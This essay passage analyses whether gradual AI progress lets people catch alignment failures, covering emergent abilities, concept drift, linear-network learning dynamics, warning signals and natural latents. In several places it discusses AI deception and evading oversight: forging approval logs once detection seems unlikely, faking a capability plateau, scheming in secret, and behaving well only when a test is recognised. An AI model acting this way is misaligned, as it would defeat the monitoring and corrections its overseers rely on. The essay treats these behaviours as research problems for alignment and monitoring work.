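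Kulveit thinks people who picture a sudden jump in capabilities tend to sort AI systems into weak ones that won't kill anyone but can't help with alignment, and strong ones that could help but will kill everyone by default. On this view, what engineers learn from weak systems is of little use with strong ones. If progress is gradual, however, there are also moderately strong systems, systems that reason generally but only within limits, and systems that try to deceive people and do it badly.

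These in-between systems would probably give people more than one attempt at alignment. People could also, at least in principle, align a system about as capable as its makers and then preserve that alignment while training its successors. Kulveit imagines developers who train a large model and constantly check it on "tripwire" tasks that test for deception. If deception improves gradually, the model won't go from being bad at it to killing everyone in one training step. At some point the developers will have a model that is inclined to deceive but not yet good at it. They can test remedies on this model and show it to sceptics, and they can slow down or stop if its scores start to rise sharply. In the server example, an early agent might forge a log entry so clumsily that the company notices and learns what the agent has been treating as approval.

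The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post about the book's critics, quotes him as saying that people should ask whether humans can align a system slightly short of AGI, then whether humans and that system together can align AGI, and so on for stronger systems, rather than whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. The post also includes a remark by Christiano, who agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try but says they can learn something from earlier failures.

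Kulveit says that continuity does not solve alignment. People might align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. They might also succeed in giving AI the confused values of the early twenty-first century and fill the future with things of little worth.

Intermediate systems help most if they become useful for alignment research before they become dangerous, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee that order. Developers could take their time studying an alignment failure in a system too weak to carry out its plans. But a system whose alignment failed at about human level might be dangerous before it was much help with the research.

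### How smoothly abilities grow

Overall measures of AI progress look fairly smooth. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Scores on single benchmarks can rise much more abruptly. On ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best model score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

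Progress can look smooth on an index of many skills even when AI systems acquire each skill suddenly. Suppose an index averages 100 skills, and AI systems acquire each one all at once, at moments spread evenly over five years. The index then rises by 20 points a year, one point at a time.

A steady index is therefore decent evidence that abilities have not all been jumping together, as they would in a general sharp left turn. It is much weaker evidence about the few abilities that would expose a particular mismatch. Learning how to write to the log, for instance, might be enough to expose the server agent's concept of approval.

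Some jumps also owe a lot to the way people score the test. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the scorer gives credit only when all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{10}$:

$$0.80^{10} \approx 0.11, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

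Accuracy per token has gone up by 15 percentage points, and the score by almost 50. An extra percentage point of accuracy per token adds about 0.02 points to the score when $p$ is 0.5, but about 6 points when $p$ is 0.95. So a model can improve for a long time while its score barely changes, then seem to acquire the ability suddenly.

This matters for the history of "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-3, which could multiply two-digit numbers without being explicitly trained to. Only models with enough parameters and training data had such abilities. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these sudden gains came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that measures giving partial credit showed gradual improvement in the same models.

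Later work has supported them on at least one test that people had described as unpredictable. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models on three collections of text, using between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations for each model. They then looked at MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The amount of computation explained 28% of the variation in the models' loss (their prediction error) when they scored only the letter of the answer, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the option. The best accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, at 82.0% and 81.3%, so the format mainly affected how predictable progress looked.

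Held and colleagues could also predict accuracy from loss with an S-shaped curve. The curve worked for models they had not used to fit it, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

Some tasks, however, show erratic trends, and on others the trend reverses when researchers measure a model's general skill on a different body of text. On some multiple-choice tests, scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions for a while as models grow, so the average stays flat and then rises sharply. Better measurement can probably explain many jumps, but nobody has shown that it explains all of them.

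Gradual progress is less reassuring than it sounds, because many outcomes that matter outside benchmarks are all-or-nothing. If an agent needs ten successful steps to take over somebody's account, its chance of success is 11% at 0.80 per step and 60% at 0.95, assuming the steps are independent. The smooth rise in per-step success gives useful warning only if somebody tracked it beforehand and knew which value to worry about.

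Computer Go is a case where people could have known the value to watch. Players have Elo ratings, and someone rated $d$ points above an opponent should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A game-playing program that gains 200 Elo points a year goes from 400 points below a professional to 400 above in four years, and its chance of beating that professional rises from about 9% to about 91%. Anyone could forecast this because people and programs are rated on the same scale. Nobody has a comparable scale for how capable an agent must be to persuade a tired assistant to click "approve".

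### What smooth curves say about the inside of a model

In 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda proposed using smooth measures to predict a sharp left turn. They pointed to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, where performance on seven tasks rose sharply at a certain model size. The BIG-Bench paper also plotted the log-likelihood of the right answer, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. On this measure, performance on all seven tasks improved smoothly.

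In the ten-token example, the log-likelihood of the whole answer is $10 \ln p$. This is about $-6.9$ when $p$ is 0.5, $-2.2$ at 0.80 and $-0.5$ at 0.95, so it rises even while the exact-match score stays near zero.

Perez and Nanda suggested doing the same for frightening behaviour. Researchers would track how likely successive models are to give certain answers, such as ones that express a desire for power or show that the model knows it is an AI in training. A rising trend would be a warning before any model behaved that way in practice, so researchers could test remedies early. The proposal was later clarified to note that the trend might predict whether a behaviour will appear, but not exactly when.

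One of several critics in the discussion asked which point on each smooth line was supposed to signal the jump. He also objected that the proposal showed smooth lines only for the tasks that had jumped. If the tasks that stayed flat had equally smooth lines, nobody could use the lines to predict which tasks were about to jump. This seems to me the most damaging objection, though the missing lines would be easy to collect.

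Christiano was more sympathetic. He thought the smooth curves were good evidence that the models were changing smoothly underneath, and that the abruptness came from the behaviour or the way people evaluated it. To predict a jump, people would also need to know what counted as success, how long the answers were and how noisy the model's choices were. He proposed a test in which someone predicts how larger models will do using only the results of smaller ones, and he expected the predictions to succeed.

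The critic denied that gradual progress implies gradual change inside the model. He argued that an abrupt internal change could produce either a smooth or a jagged progress curve, and that only someone who already believed networks change smoothly would assume otherwise. He cited induction heads, small mechanisms for continuing patterns, which form quickly during training and leave only a slight bump in the overall loss.

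Christiano answered that induction is only one small contributor to overall loss, so a big change in it can easily go unnoticed in the average. The BIG-Bench curves were different because they compared accuracy and log-likelihood on the same questions. If both improve there, he thought, it is natural to guess that they share one underlying cause. But he admitted that smooth signs of progress don't always appear in the usual measures, and that it isn't obvious they always exist.

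Christiano's argument is stronger on those seven tasks, but the critic's point matters more for alignment-relevant concepts. A change in what a model counts as permission might affect only a tiny share of the text it predicts, just as induction does, so the model's overall loss could stay smooth. To detect the change, researchers would have to measure log-likelihoods on questions about permission that would reveal the difference.

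Even good questions can miss an ability. On Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench task, Google's PaLM models scored about 50% at every size with the standard prompt. When prompted to reason step by step, their scores rose from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest, so the earlier lack of improvement was due to the prompt.

Nanda himself expected abrupt internal changes to matter a lot. He was unsure whether deception would depend on one mechanism or many. Christiano guessed that deception would improve more smoothly than the tasks they had been discussing, because combinations of many parts tend to average out.

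Another participant doubted that anyone would know what to measure. For example, someone looking for signs of an approaching jump could estimate the probability that a chimpanzee will invent algebra. The estimate would be practically zero, even though humans, who are closely related to chimpanzees, did invent it.

Held and colleagues came close to testing the proposal when they studied risky behaviour, although they don't present their work as such a test. They used 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had built to probe for this behaviour. For each group of questions, they measured how the average probability that a model gives to the risky answer changed as the models grew. Answers that favour self-improvement, influence over others or self-replication became more likely with scale. Answers that express scheming or "incorrigibility" (resistance to correction) mostly did not. For each tenfold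 increase in computation, the probability of scheming answers changed by between $-0.06$ and $+0.02$ percentage points, depending on the training text, and that of incorrigible answers fell by 0.03 to 0.39 points.

This is mildly reassuring, but I wouldn't rely on it. The probabilities all lay between about 49% and 53%, close to chance. The models were very small by current standards and had learned only to predict text, without the later training that produces an assistant or an agent. In a chart that came up in the discussion of Perez and Nanda's proposal, the log-likelihoods of right and wrong answers rose together until models had used a little over $10^{22}$ operations, and only then separated. That is about a hundred times the computation of the largest models that Held and colleagues trained for this comparison, so their flat lines could be the part of a similar curve before the separation.

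### From smooth abilities to smooth concepts

Suppose abilities do grow smoothly. The reply still needs concepts to change at a manageable rate, and this is a separate claim. Let $a(t)$ be a system's ability at time $t$, and let $m(a)$ be the share of its decisions in which its concept and the human one give different verdicts. Then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m'(a) \cdot a'(t).$$

Steady progress limits $a'(t)$, the rate at which ability grows, but not $m'(a)$, the amount of new disagreement that each bit of ability brings. Suppose ability rises by 15 points a year, and disagreement rises from 5% to 45% of decisions as ability increases by two points. Both curves are continuous, but the whole rise in disagreement takes about seven weeks. A company that needs three months to investigate a failure and retrain its model will still be working on the first cases when the rise ends. These figures are invented,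 and a less steep $m$ would give the company years.

Smooth progress doesn't guarantee that mismatches will shrink, either. Held and colleagues compare a model's errors on two kinds of text by writing their ratio as

$$G(F) = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta},$$

where $F$ is the amount of computation, $\gamma$ sets the starting ratio and $\Delta\beta$ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the second kind improves more slowly, $\Delta\beta$ is positive and the ratio grows, even though errors fall on both.

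One study found that as models grew, their performance improved on every variety of written English tested, but at different rates. Canadian English caught up somewhat with American English, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. On MMLU, however, the gaps between academic subjects narrowed. Dialects aren't alignment-relevant concepts, but a similar gap could widen between ordinary and unusual cases of consent. A model might improve steadily on the ordinary cases and much more slowly on the unusual ones, and an average over both would hide the difference.

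Gradual progress can also make a particular action possible quite suddenly, as Steven Byrnes argued in a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*. If yesterday's AI had no way to kill everyone and today's slightly better one does, the difference matters however small the improvement was, because a very dangerous situation has become reachable. Kulveit would rather aim for a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. Byrnes agrees that this would be good but doubts it is realistic, because defences would have to hold against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, attempts to trick people into nuclear war and other threats. The people building the defences would also face laws and public suspicion that a rogue AI could ignore.

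A model can also reach new situations without any new training. A participant in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* imagines someone taking an existing language model, running it in a constant loop and giving it a long-term memory. The model would be no cleverer, but it might start acting on its own overnight. Its concepts would be the same, but tests from the day before would have covered few of the situations it now met.

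Choices can also turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of whatever it wants if it forges an approval undetected, and loses 99 if somebody catches it. Forging is worthwhile only if its chance of escaping detection is above 99%. As the agent gets better at hiding, that chance might creep from 95% to 99.5%, and the agent would switch from never forging to forging whenever it could once the chance passed 99%. Kulveit's clumsy deceivers would show up if weak systems tried to deceive people and failed, but a system that could tell it would fail might not try. Its operators would probably be pleased, because it would look like an agent that had learned to avoid forbidden actions.

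Readers of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about this possibility. One commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argues that several generations of AI might scheme in secret, so the first version able to take over would be the first real test of all the earlier alignment work. Others reply that scheming is an assumption, and that engineers make cars safer through steady improvement without "solving" car safety. Another commenter points to the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because cold seals in a booster let hot gas escape. The seals could only hold or fail, and a slightly worse seal could destroy the whole vehicle.

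Buck Shlegeris, quoted in the same post, asks the more useful question of whether people would have found the relevant problems in weaker systems if they had looked harder, even if systems that can take over differ sharply from those that cannot. If the mismatch between concepts is fixed, they often could. For example, a test in which people forge a log entry works even if the agent is too weak to forge one itself. But a system that recognizes the test and behaves well for that reason is much harder to catch.

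### Slopes that are too steep to climb slowly

Byrnes also asked whether a steep slope is any better than a step in practice. He imagined somebody inventing a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow. In its first day of training, a system goes from random behaviour to the level of a preschooler, and in its second day it reaches superintelligence. He argued that this scenario, which he didn't claim was realistic, meets Kulveit's definition of continuity while seeming to offer none of the benefits.

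Kulveit thought it would still offer some. A system that learned so fast would probably have predecessors that also learned fast and generalized widely, so the world would already look very different. Developers with a sensible monitoring system should also notice when the model passes roughly human level and stop training. When asked why they would have one, he suggested that a smaller AI disaster might already have taught people that AI was dangerous.

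Someone else pointed out that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level until it was much stronger, much as some animals pretend to be injured or dead. If an AI could do this, monitoring would show its capabilities levelling off while they actually kept rising.

Byrnes thinks that even the couple of years he expects would be too short to find and apply difficult safety solutions, and that competition would prevent a pause. Thirty years, he says, would be "a different game". Kulveit is more hopeful about the two-year case, because AI might frighten people by becoming good at manipulating them before it becomes generally capable, and less general systems might bring enough economic benefit to weaken the race for AGI.

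The disagreement here is mostly about how quickly institutions can respond, not about mathematics. Gradual change helps if people can notice a problem, agree on what it means, and act before the system changes further. If they can't, gradual change is no better than sudden change. Automated monitoring could make noticing problems much faster. It would probably take longer to work out what a consent failure means, and whether the remedy has corrected the system's concept of consent or only its handling of that example.

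Kulveit also distinguishes smoothness in real time from smoothness in learning time. The progress of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, looks much less sudden when plotted against learning effort instead of date. This helps explain where the leap came from, but people respond to AI in real time. If a company doubles the speed of training, progress may stay just as smooth in learning time while everyone outside the company has half as long to react.

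### Changes too small to notice

A very slow change brings a different problem, because each step may be too small to attract attention. Suppose the company with the server agent replaces its model 50 times, and each new version permanently reclassifies 1% of the cases that the agent still classified in the original way. The company compares every version with the previous one on a fixed set of cases, but investigates only if at least 2% of the answers differ. With 200 cases, a 1% change is two answers, which a busy tester could easily dismiss as noise.

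The alarm never goes off. After 50 versions, however, the share of cases that have changed is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395.$$

Nearly two-fifths of the agent's verdicts about approval are different from those of the first version, and every step along the way looked fine.

Comparing each version with a fixed human reference would catch this early. If people had written down the correct verdicts at the start, and the first version agreed with them, the difference would be about 1.99% after two updates and 2.97% after three. The company would investigate the third update instead of missing all 50. In a real system some changes might cancel out and slow the drift, but comparing neighbouring versions would still not show the total drift.

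A fixed reference covers only the cases people thought to include, and a more capable agent will meet others. Some changes will also be improvements, if the first version misunderstood the operator in ways nobody had noticed. The company might be tempted to save money by letting the previous model label new cases for the next one. The reference would then drift along with the agent, and the alarm would again fail to detect the change.

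The same arithmetic affects any attempt to carry a translation from one model to the next. This is one of the more attractive uses of continuity. Researchers might learn how a weak model represents approval while its ontology is still close to ours, then adjust their translation a little for each successor. De Blanc's map $\phi$ does this for a single change of ontology. Over many changes, the translation becomes a chain,

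$$U \circ \phi_1 \circ \phi_2 \circ \cdots \circ \phi_{50},$$

in which each $\phi_i$ takes the states of one model back to those of the model before it. If each link gets 99% of the remaining cases right and later links never repair earlier mistakes, the chain gets only about 60% right at the end. A link might fail as de Blanc's map did on the middle square of the corridor, and a second map could spread that confusion further.

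Translating directly from the latest model's concepts to human ones would avoid the accumulated error. But the translation would have to handle all the differences between the two ontologies at once, which is the difficulty the chain was supposed to remove. Researchers could instead update the translation at each step and regularly check it against cases that people have judged for themselves. This seems to me the best option, at least for cases that people can still judge.

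### Which version the reply answers

The reply is strongest against the fixed-mismatch version. If the server agent's new situations arrive slowly, the company can learn from the first few divergences even if it never finds out exactly how the agent represents approval. This works only if somebody checks the decisions against what the operator wanted, the early mistakes are mild, and the agent isn't hiding them. Those are substantial conditions, but a careful company could meet the first and has some control over the others.

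The reply to the ontology-shift version depends more heavily on the assumption that people can follow the changes. In the discussion beneath *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, Byrnes accepts that continuous re-alignment would "definitely eliminate" sharp-left-turn problems if AIs always had basically the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as their supervisors, but he calls that assumption dubious. It also rules out an ontology shift from the start, so relying on it doesn't answer someone who expects one.

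The reply may need only the weaker assumption that each new system's supervisors have concepts close enough to its own to understand its mistakes. Those supervisors could include the previous system, as in MacAskill's chain. People would then rely on a series of AI supervisors whose concepts might have drifted, so they would still need to compare the latest supervisors' verdicts with their own judgments.

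Even a perfect translation wouldn't settle cases where the operator's own concept of approval has several possible successors. In those cases, a gradual shift helps mainly by giving the company time to ask her which one she means.

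## What the mathematics of learning says about sudden change

Training adjusts a network's weights in very small steps. Christiano and his critic disagreed about whether a model trained this way can still change abruptly inside, and neither offered a proof. For one very simple kind of network, researchers can work out the whole course of learning exactly.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, did this for a *deep linear network* that learns to predict the properties of things. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output estimates how far the item has each property, such as being able to fly. Between them are two tables of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, so the prediction for an input $x$ is

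$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x.$$

A single table could make the same predictions. Splitting it in two affects only how the network learns, but that is enough to produce sudden changes.

### How a linear network learns a distinction

Suppose the training data list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The broadest distinction is between animals and plants, and finer ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds these distinctions in the data and gives each one a strength $s$. The strength is larger if the distinction accounts for more of the pattern of which items have which properties.

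The network learns each distinction separately, provided that its inputs are nearly uncorrelated, its initial weights are small and random, and its learning steps are small. If $a$ is the strength with which it has learned a distinction so far, then

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

The factor $a$ makes the start slow. Each table holds part of the distinction, and the size of each table's update depends on the weights in the other, so neither changes much while both are close to zero. Growth speeds up as $a$ rises, then slows as $a$ approaches $s$ and little error remains. The solution is

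$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

Here $t$ is training time in epochs (complete passes through the data) and $a_0$ is the strength at the start. The constant $\tau$, which sets the pace, equals $1/(P\lambda)$, where $P$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The table shows when a distinction reaches 10% and 90% of its full strength in three cases.

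| Strength $s$ | Start $a_0$ | Reaches 10% | Reaches 90% | Length of rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.35τ | 2.45τ | 1.10τ |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 3.08τ | 4.18τ | 1.10τ |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 4.02τ | 8.41τ | 4.39τ |

With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.00001, $\tau$ is 100 epochs. In the first case, the network would show very little of the distinction for 135 epochs and learn most of it in the next 110.

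Starting a thousand times closer to zero more than doubles the wait but doesn't change the length of the rise. The rise from 10% to 90% always takes about $2.2\tau/s$, so someone who checked the network every $0.1\tau$ would see about eleven stages of it in either of the first two cases. Saxe and colleagues prove that the transition takes up a vanishing share of training as the initial weights shrink to zero. This happens only because the wait gets longer. The solution also requires $\tau/s$ to be many epochs, so it can't describe a concept that appears in a single step.

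A network with only one layer of weights has no such delay. It learns fastest at the beginning, and every distinction, whatever its strength, reaches 10% at about $0.11\tau$ and 90% at about $2.30\tau$. The sudden rise therefore comes from having more than one layer.

### Errors between two transitions

In the third case, the distinction is a quarter as strong as in the first. When the stronger distinction reaches 90%, the weaker one is at only about 2%. A network can therefore have a broad concept for a while without the finer one it needs. After it learns to tell animals from plants, but before it learns to tell birds from fish, it partly attributes flying to salmon. This error grows and then shrinks, although the training data never change. Saxe and colleagues compare it to children's belief that worms have bones. The error occurs because training reduces the total error across all items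 as fast as possible, even if a few predictions get worse on the way.

The server agent could go through a similar stage, learning to tell approved changes from unapproved ones long before it learned to tell real approvals from mere log entries. If its training data never contained an entry without an approval, the second distinction would have a strength $s$ of zero, and a linear network would never learn it, however long it trained on ordinary cases. Adding forged entries would increase $s$, which would shorten both the delay before the network began to learn the distinction noticeably and the time it then took to learn it.

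The overall error is a poor guide to these changes. Learning a distinction completely reduces the squared error in proportion to $s^2$, so learning the weaker distinction in the table reduces it only a sixteenth as much as learning the stronger one. This supports the critic's point that a large change inside a model can leave its overall loss smooth.

Anyone who knew which distinction to look for and could measure its $a$ directly could predict the sudden change well in advance. Early in training, $a$ grows almost exponentially, so its logarithm rises almost linearly. In the first case, $a$ is about 0.0074 at $0.5\tau$ and 0.053 at $\tau$, when it is still under 3% of full strength. Those two measurements imply that $s$ is about 1.98, close to the true value of 2, and that the distinction will reach 10% of full strength at about $1.34\tau$. In a linear network, a researcher could calculate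 the strength of every distinction from the data before training began.

### What a linear model leaves out

A linear network can only add up contributions from its inputs. Saxe and colleagues list things it therefore cannot do, including computations that depend on context, reasoning about other minds, working out causes, and keeping track of who did what in an event. Consent involves all four, because whether a "yes" counts depends on what the person knew, who was asking, and what would have happened if she had refused.

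The model also has no real ontology shifts, because the data fix the set of distinctions from the start and training only strengthens them. A linear network can learn to split animals into birds and fish, but it never replaces "animal" itself with a better category. The mathematics therefore shows how a concept might appear suddenly, but it is much less informative about how an existing concept might break down.

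Network size also matters because, according to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a network whose hidden layer has fewer units than there are distinctions learns only the strongest ones. A larger network trained on the same data could then learn a distinction that the smaller one lacked, and even a thorough study of the smaller network's weights would not have shown the distinction forming.

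The S-shaped rise also occurs in some nonlinear networks. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network on many tasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular small set of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks were much more common than others. A simple model with one adjustable number reproduced the rise of several skills as training time, data or network size increased. These tasks are very artificial, and the researchers chose them so that each skill would be separate from the rest, whereas honesty and consent probably overlap much more.

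### Which transitions give warning

If nobody can measure a concept directly, something measurable might still change before the concept does. Physicists have studied such warning signs in materials, where they precede only some abrupt changes.

Physicists classify phase transitions using the *free energy*, a quantity that a system at a fixed temperature tends to minimise. In a *first-order transition*, such as water freezing, the free energy changes continuously with temperature, but its first derivative jumps. In a *second-order transition*, such as iron losing its magnetism when heated, the first derivative is also continuous, but the second derivative jumps.

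The difference matters for warnings because of what happens to the state the system is in. Imagine a ball in a valley that small random kicks keep pushing around. If $x$ is its distance from the bottom and $k$ is the steepness of the sides, then without the kicks

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx,$$

so the ball takes a time of about $1/k$ to recover from a push. The variance of its position under the random kicks is also proportional to $1/k$. As a second-order transition approaches, the valley flattens out and $k$ falls towards zero. If $k$ drops from 1 to 0.1, the ball takes ten times as long to recover, and its variance is ten times as large. Both changes are visible before the transition happens.

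In a first-order transition, another valley becomes deeper while the ball's own valley keeps its shape. $k$ need not change, so the ball recovers as quickly as before until a kick carries it over the ridge. Sometimes a small seed of the new state forms first, such as an ice crystal in cold water. An observer might detect the seed, but only after the transition has begun.

These ideas apply to neural networks only by analogy, since a network in training hasn't settled into an equilibrium. The deep linear network doesn't fit either type very well. During the long period before the change, it sits near an unstable point rather than a stable one, and small amounts of a distinction grow at the constant rate $2s/\tau$. Someone watching for slower recovery would see nothing unusual, but could detect the change from the growth of $a$.

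### Watching for losses that move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed a more general warning signal in 2026. A new ability should affect many examples at once, so when training starts to move the network towards it, the losses on those examples should begin to rise and fall together, perhaps before their average improves.

To measure this, researchers choose a *probe set* of examples and record the loss on each one at regular intervals. Over a sliding window of $W$ recordings, they calculate the covariance of every pair of examples,

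$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=1}^{W}\big(\ell_i(t)-\bar{\ell}_i\big)\big(\ell_j(t)-\bar{\ell}_j\big),$$

where $\ell_i(t)$ is the loss on example $i$ at recording $t$ and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is its average over the window. The eigenvalues of the table $C$ show how much of the variation follows each independent pattern. Hennick and Corlouer use the variance of these eigenvalues as the warning signal.

With four examples, eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1 mean that the losses vary in four equally strong, independent ways, and the signal is zero. If the eigenvalues become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total variation is the same, but almost all of it follows one pattern, and the signal rises to 2.43. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the losses on the probe set.

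Hennick and Corlouer expect the signal to also detect some first-order transitions. In their picture, the network has to find a narrow valley in the landscape of possible weights before it can move down it. The losses should start to move together while the network is turning into the valley, before the new ability is strong enough to use.

They tested the signal on four kinds of known transition and found it in all of them. The first three were transitions in deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads, and *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. The fourth, and the most relevant to alignment, was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

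However, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, points out that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times, false-alarm rates, calibration or comparison with simpler methods. This is a serious gap, because finding a signal near a known transition doesn't show how often the same signal appears when nothing is about to happen. A model could also learn something gradually and still produce losses that move together.

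The choice of probe set matters even more for a concept like approval. The signal can show the agent learning to distinguish the log from the operator's actual approval only if the set contains cases where the two differ. Even then, the signal might show that the agent is learning something about those cases, but not whether it is learning to respect approval or to forge it.

### Scoring the warnings

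Howe tested a different signal much more strictly, using small language models that learn induction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. It relies on a simpler *previous-token head*, which gives each position information about the token just before it. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points, and used the formation of the previous-token head to predict when each model would acquire induction.

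Models that formed the heads earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a nearly perfect rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The best rule based on overall loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when the change was already under way.

Howe also trained models that could never learn induction, because their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer. The warning rule gave no false alarms for these models. But in a second artificial language, where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten models that couldn't acquire induction. Combining the rule with an early trace of the behaviour removed all ten false alarms.

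The warning lasted longer when training was slower, and halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the signal typically appeared after about 84% of the time to the transition, so a signal at step 5,000 would suggest a change at about step 5,950. Howe then used this pattern to predict a range for the transition in five new runs, and all five fell within it.

These are the most convincing forecasts described here, but they come from one researcher's tests of one ability in tiny models. They also worked because researchers already knew that induction needs a previous-token head. Howe then tried a signal that required no such knowledge, and it first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking. In a follow-up test, it gave false alarms, and it had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training.

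Other work on grokking has also found warning signs. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that, in earlier experiments on arithmetic, a measure of the loss landscape's curvature began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised. Artificially increasing the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner, though, so the rise seems to be a symptom of the change rather than its cause. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) gives counterexamples in which several commonly used indicators are present but grokking never happens.

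### When two world models must share a concept

Warning signals might show that an AI's concepts are changing, but people would still want to know whether they could translate the new concepts into their own. Soares saw some promise in Wentworth's idea that the world determines which concepts are useful, and there is now a mathematical result along those lines.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, whose world models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains $X_1$ and $X_2$ with a *latent*, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. For example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be the detailed motions of the molecules in two separate parts of a gas, and the latent could be the gas's temperature.

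Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers. Two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$ matter.

1. *Mediation* means that $\Lambda$ explains everything the two observations have in common, so that once its value is known they are independent: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
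2. *Redundancy* means that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one. You can estimate it accurately from a fairly small part of the gas, and once you know it, the motions in one part give you almost no further information about those in a distant part.

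Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. It is fairly intuitive that redundancy is sufficient. Redundancy means that Alice can read her latent from either observation, so it is information that the two observations share. Mediation means that Bob's latent explains everything the observations share, so it must contain that information too.

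For the other half, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once he knows $X_1$, $X_2$ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of each variable, which is what redundancy requires.

The result also holds approximately. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no question is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is known. If Bob's latent misses mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and either observation alone leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

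### Whether consent is a natural latent

Suppose a patient has an operation, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be what she says and does before and after it. Her consent would be a natural latent only if people could tell from either one whether she had consented.

Observers can often tell before an operation whether a patient has consented, but her behaviour afterwards is less reliable evidence. She might consent and then complain because the operation went badly, or never consent and keep quiet because she is afraid of the surgeon. Suppose that consent and its absence are equally likely, and that either observation alone gives the right answer 99% of the time. Each observation then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about consent, so if mediation holds exactly, an AI's latent leaves at most 0.16 bits. At 90% accuracy, the limit rises to 0.94 bits, which is almost no guarantee because there was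 only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with.

Mediation is an even bigger problem, because a simple yes or no doesn't explain everything that connects the patient's behaviour before and after. If she agreed reluctantly, for example, she may both hesitate beforehand and regret it later. A richer latent could include her reluctance, her understanding and the pressure on her, but it would be harder to work out from either observation alone, so making the concept detailed enough for mediation tends to break redundancy.

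People's *judgements* about consent may do better. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a biased coin flipped 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the more common result in the first batch is almost always the more common one in the second. Knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which result was more common in the first, so any latent variable that fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

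The arithmetic for the coin flips also applies when 2,000 people in two panels judge whether a case involves consent, provided that they judge independently and that cases range evenly from those nobody calls consent to those everybody does. If an AI's model fully explained why the panels tend to agree, it would contain almost enough information to work out the majority verdict. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about cases where people are almost evenly divided. The cases that a more able AI creates may often be of this kind, because people have had no time to form a shared view of them.

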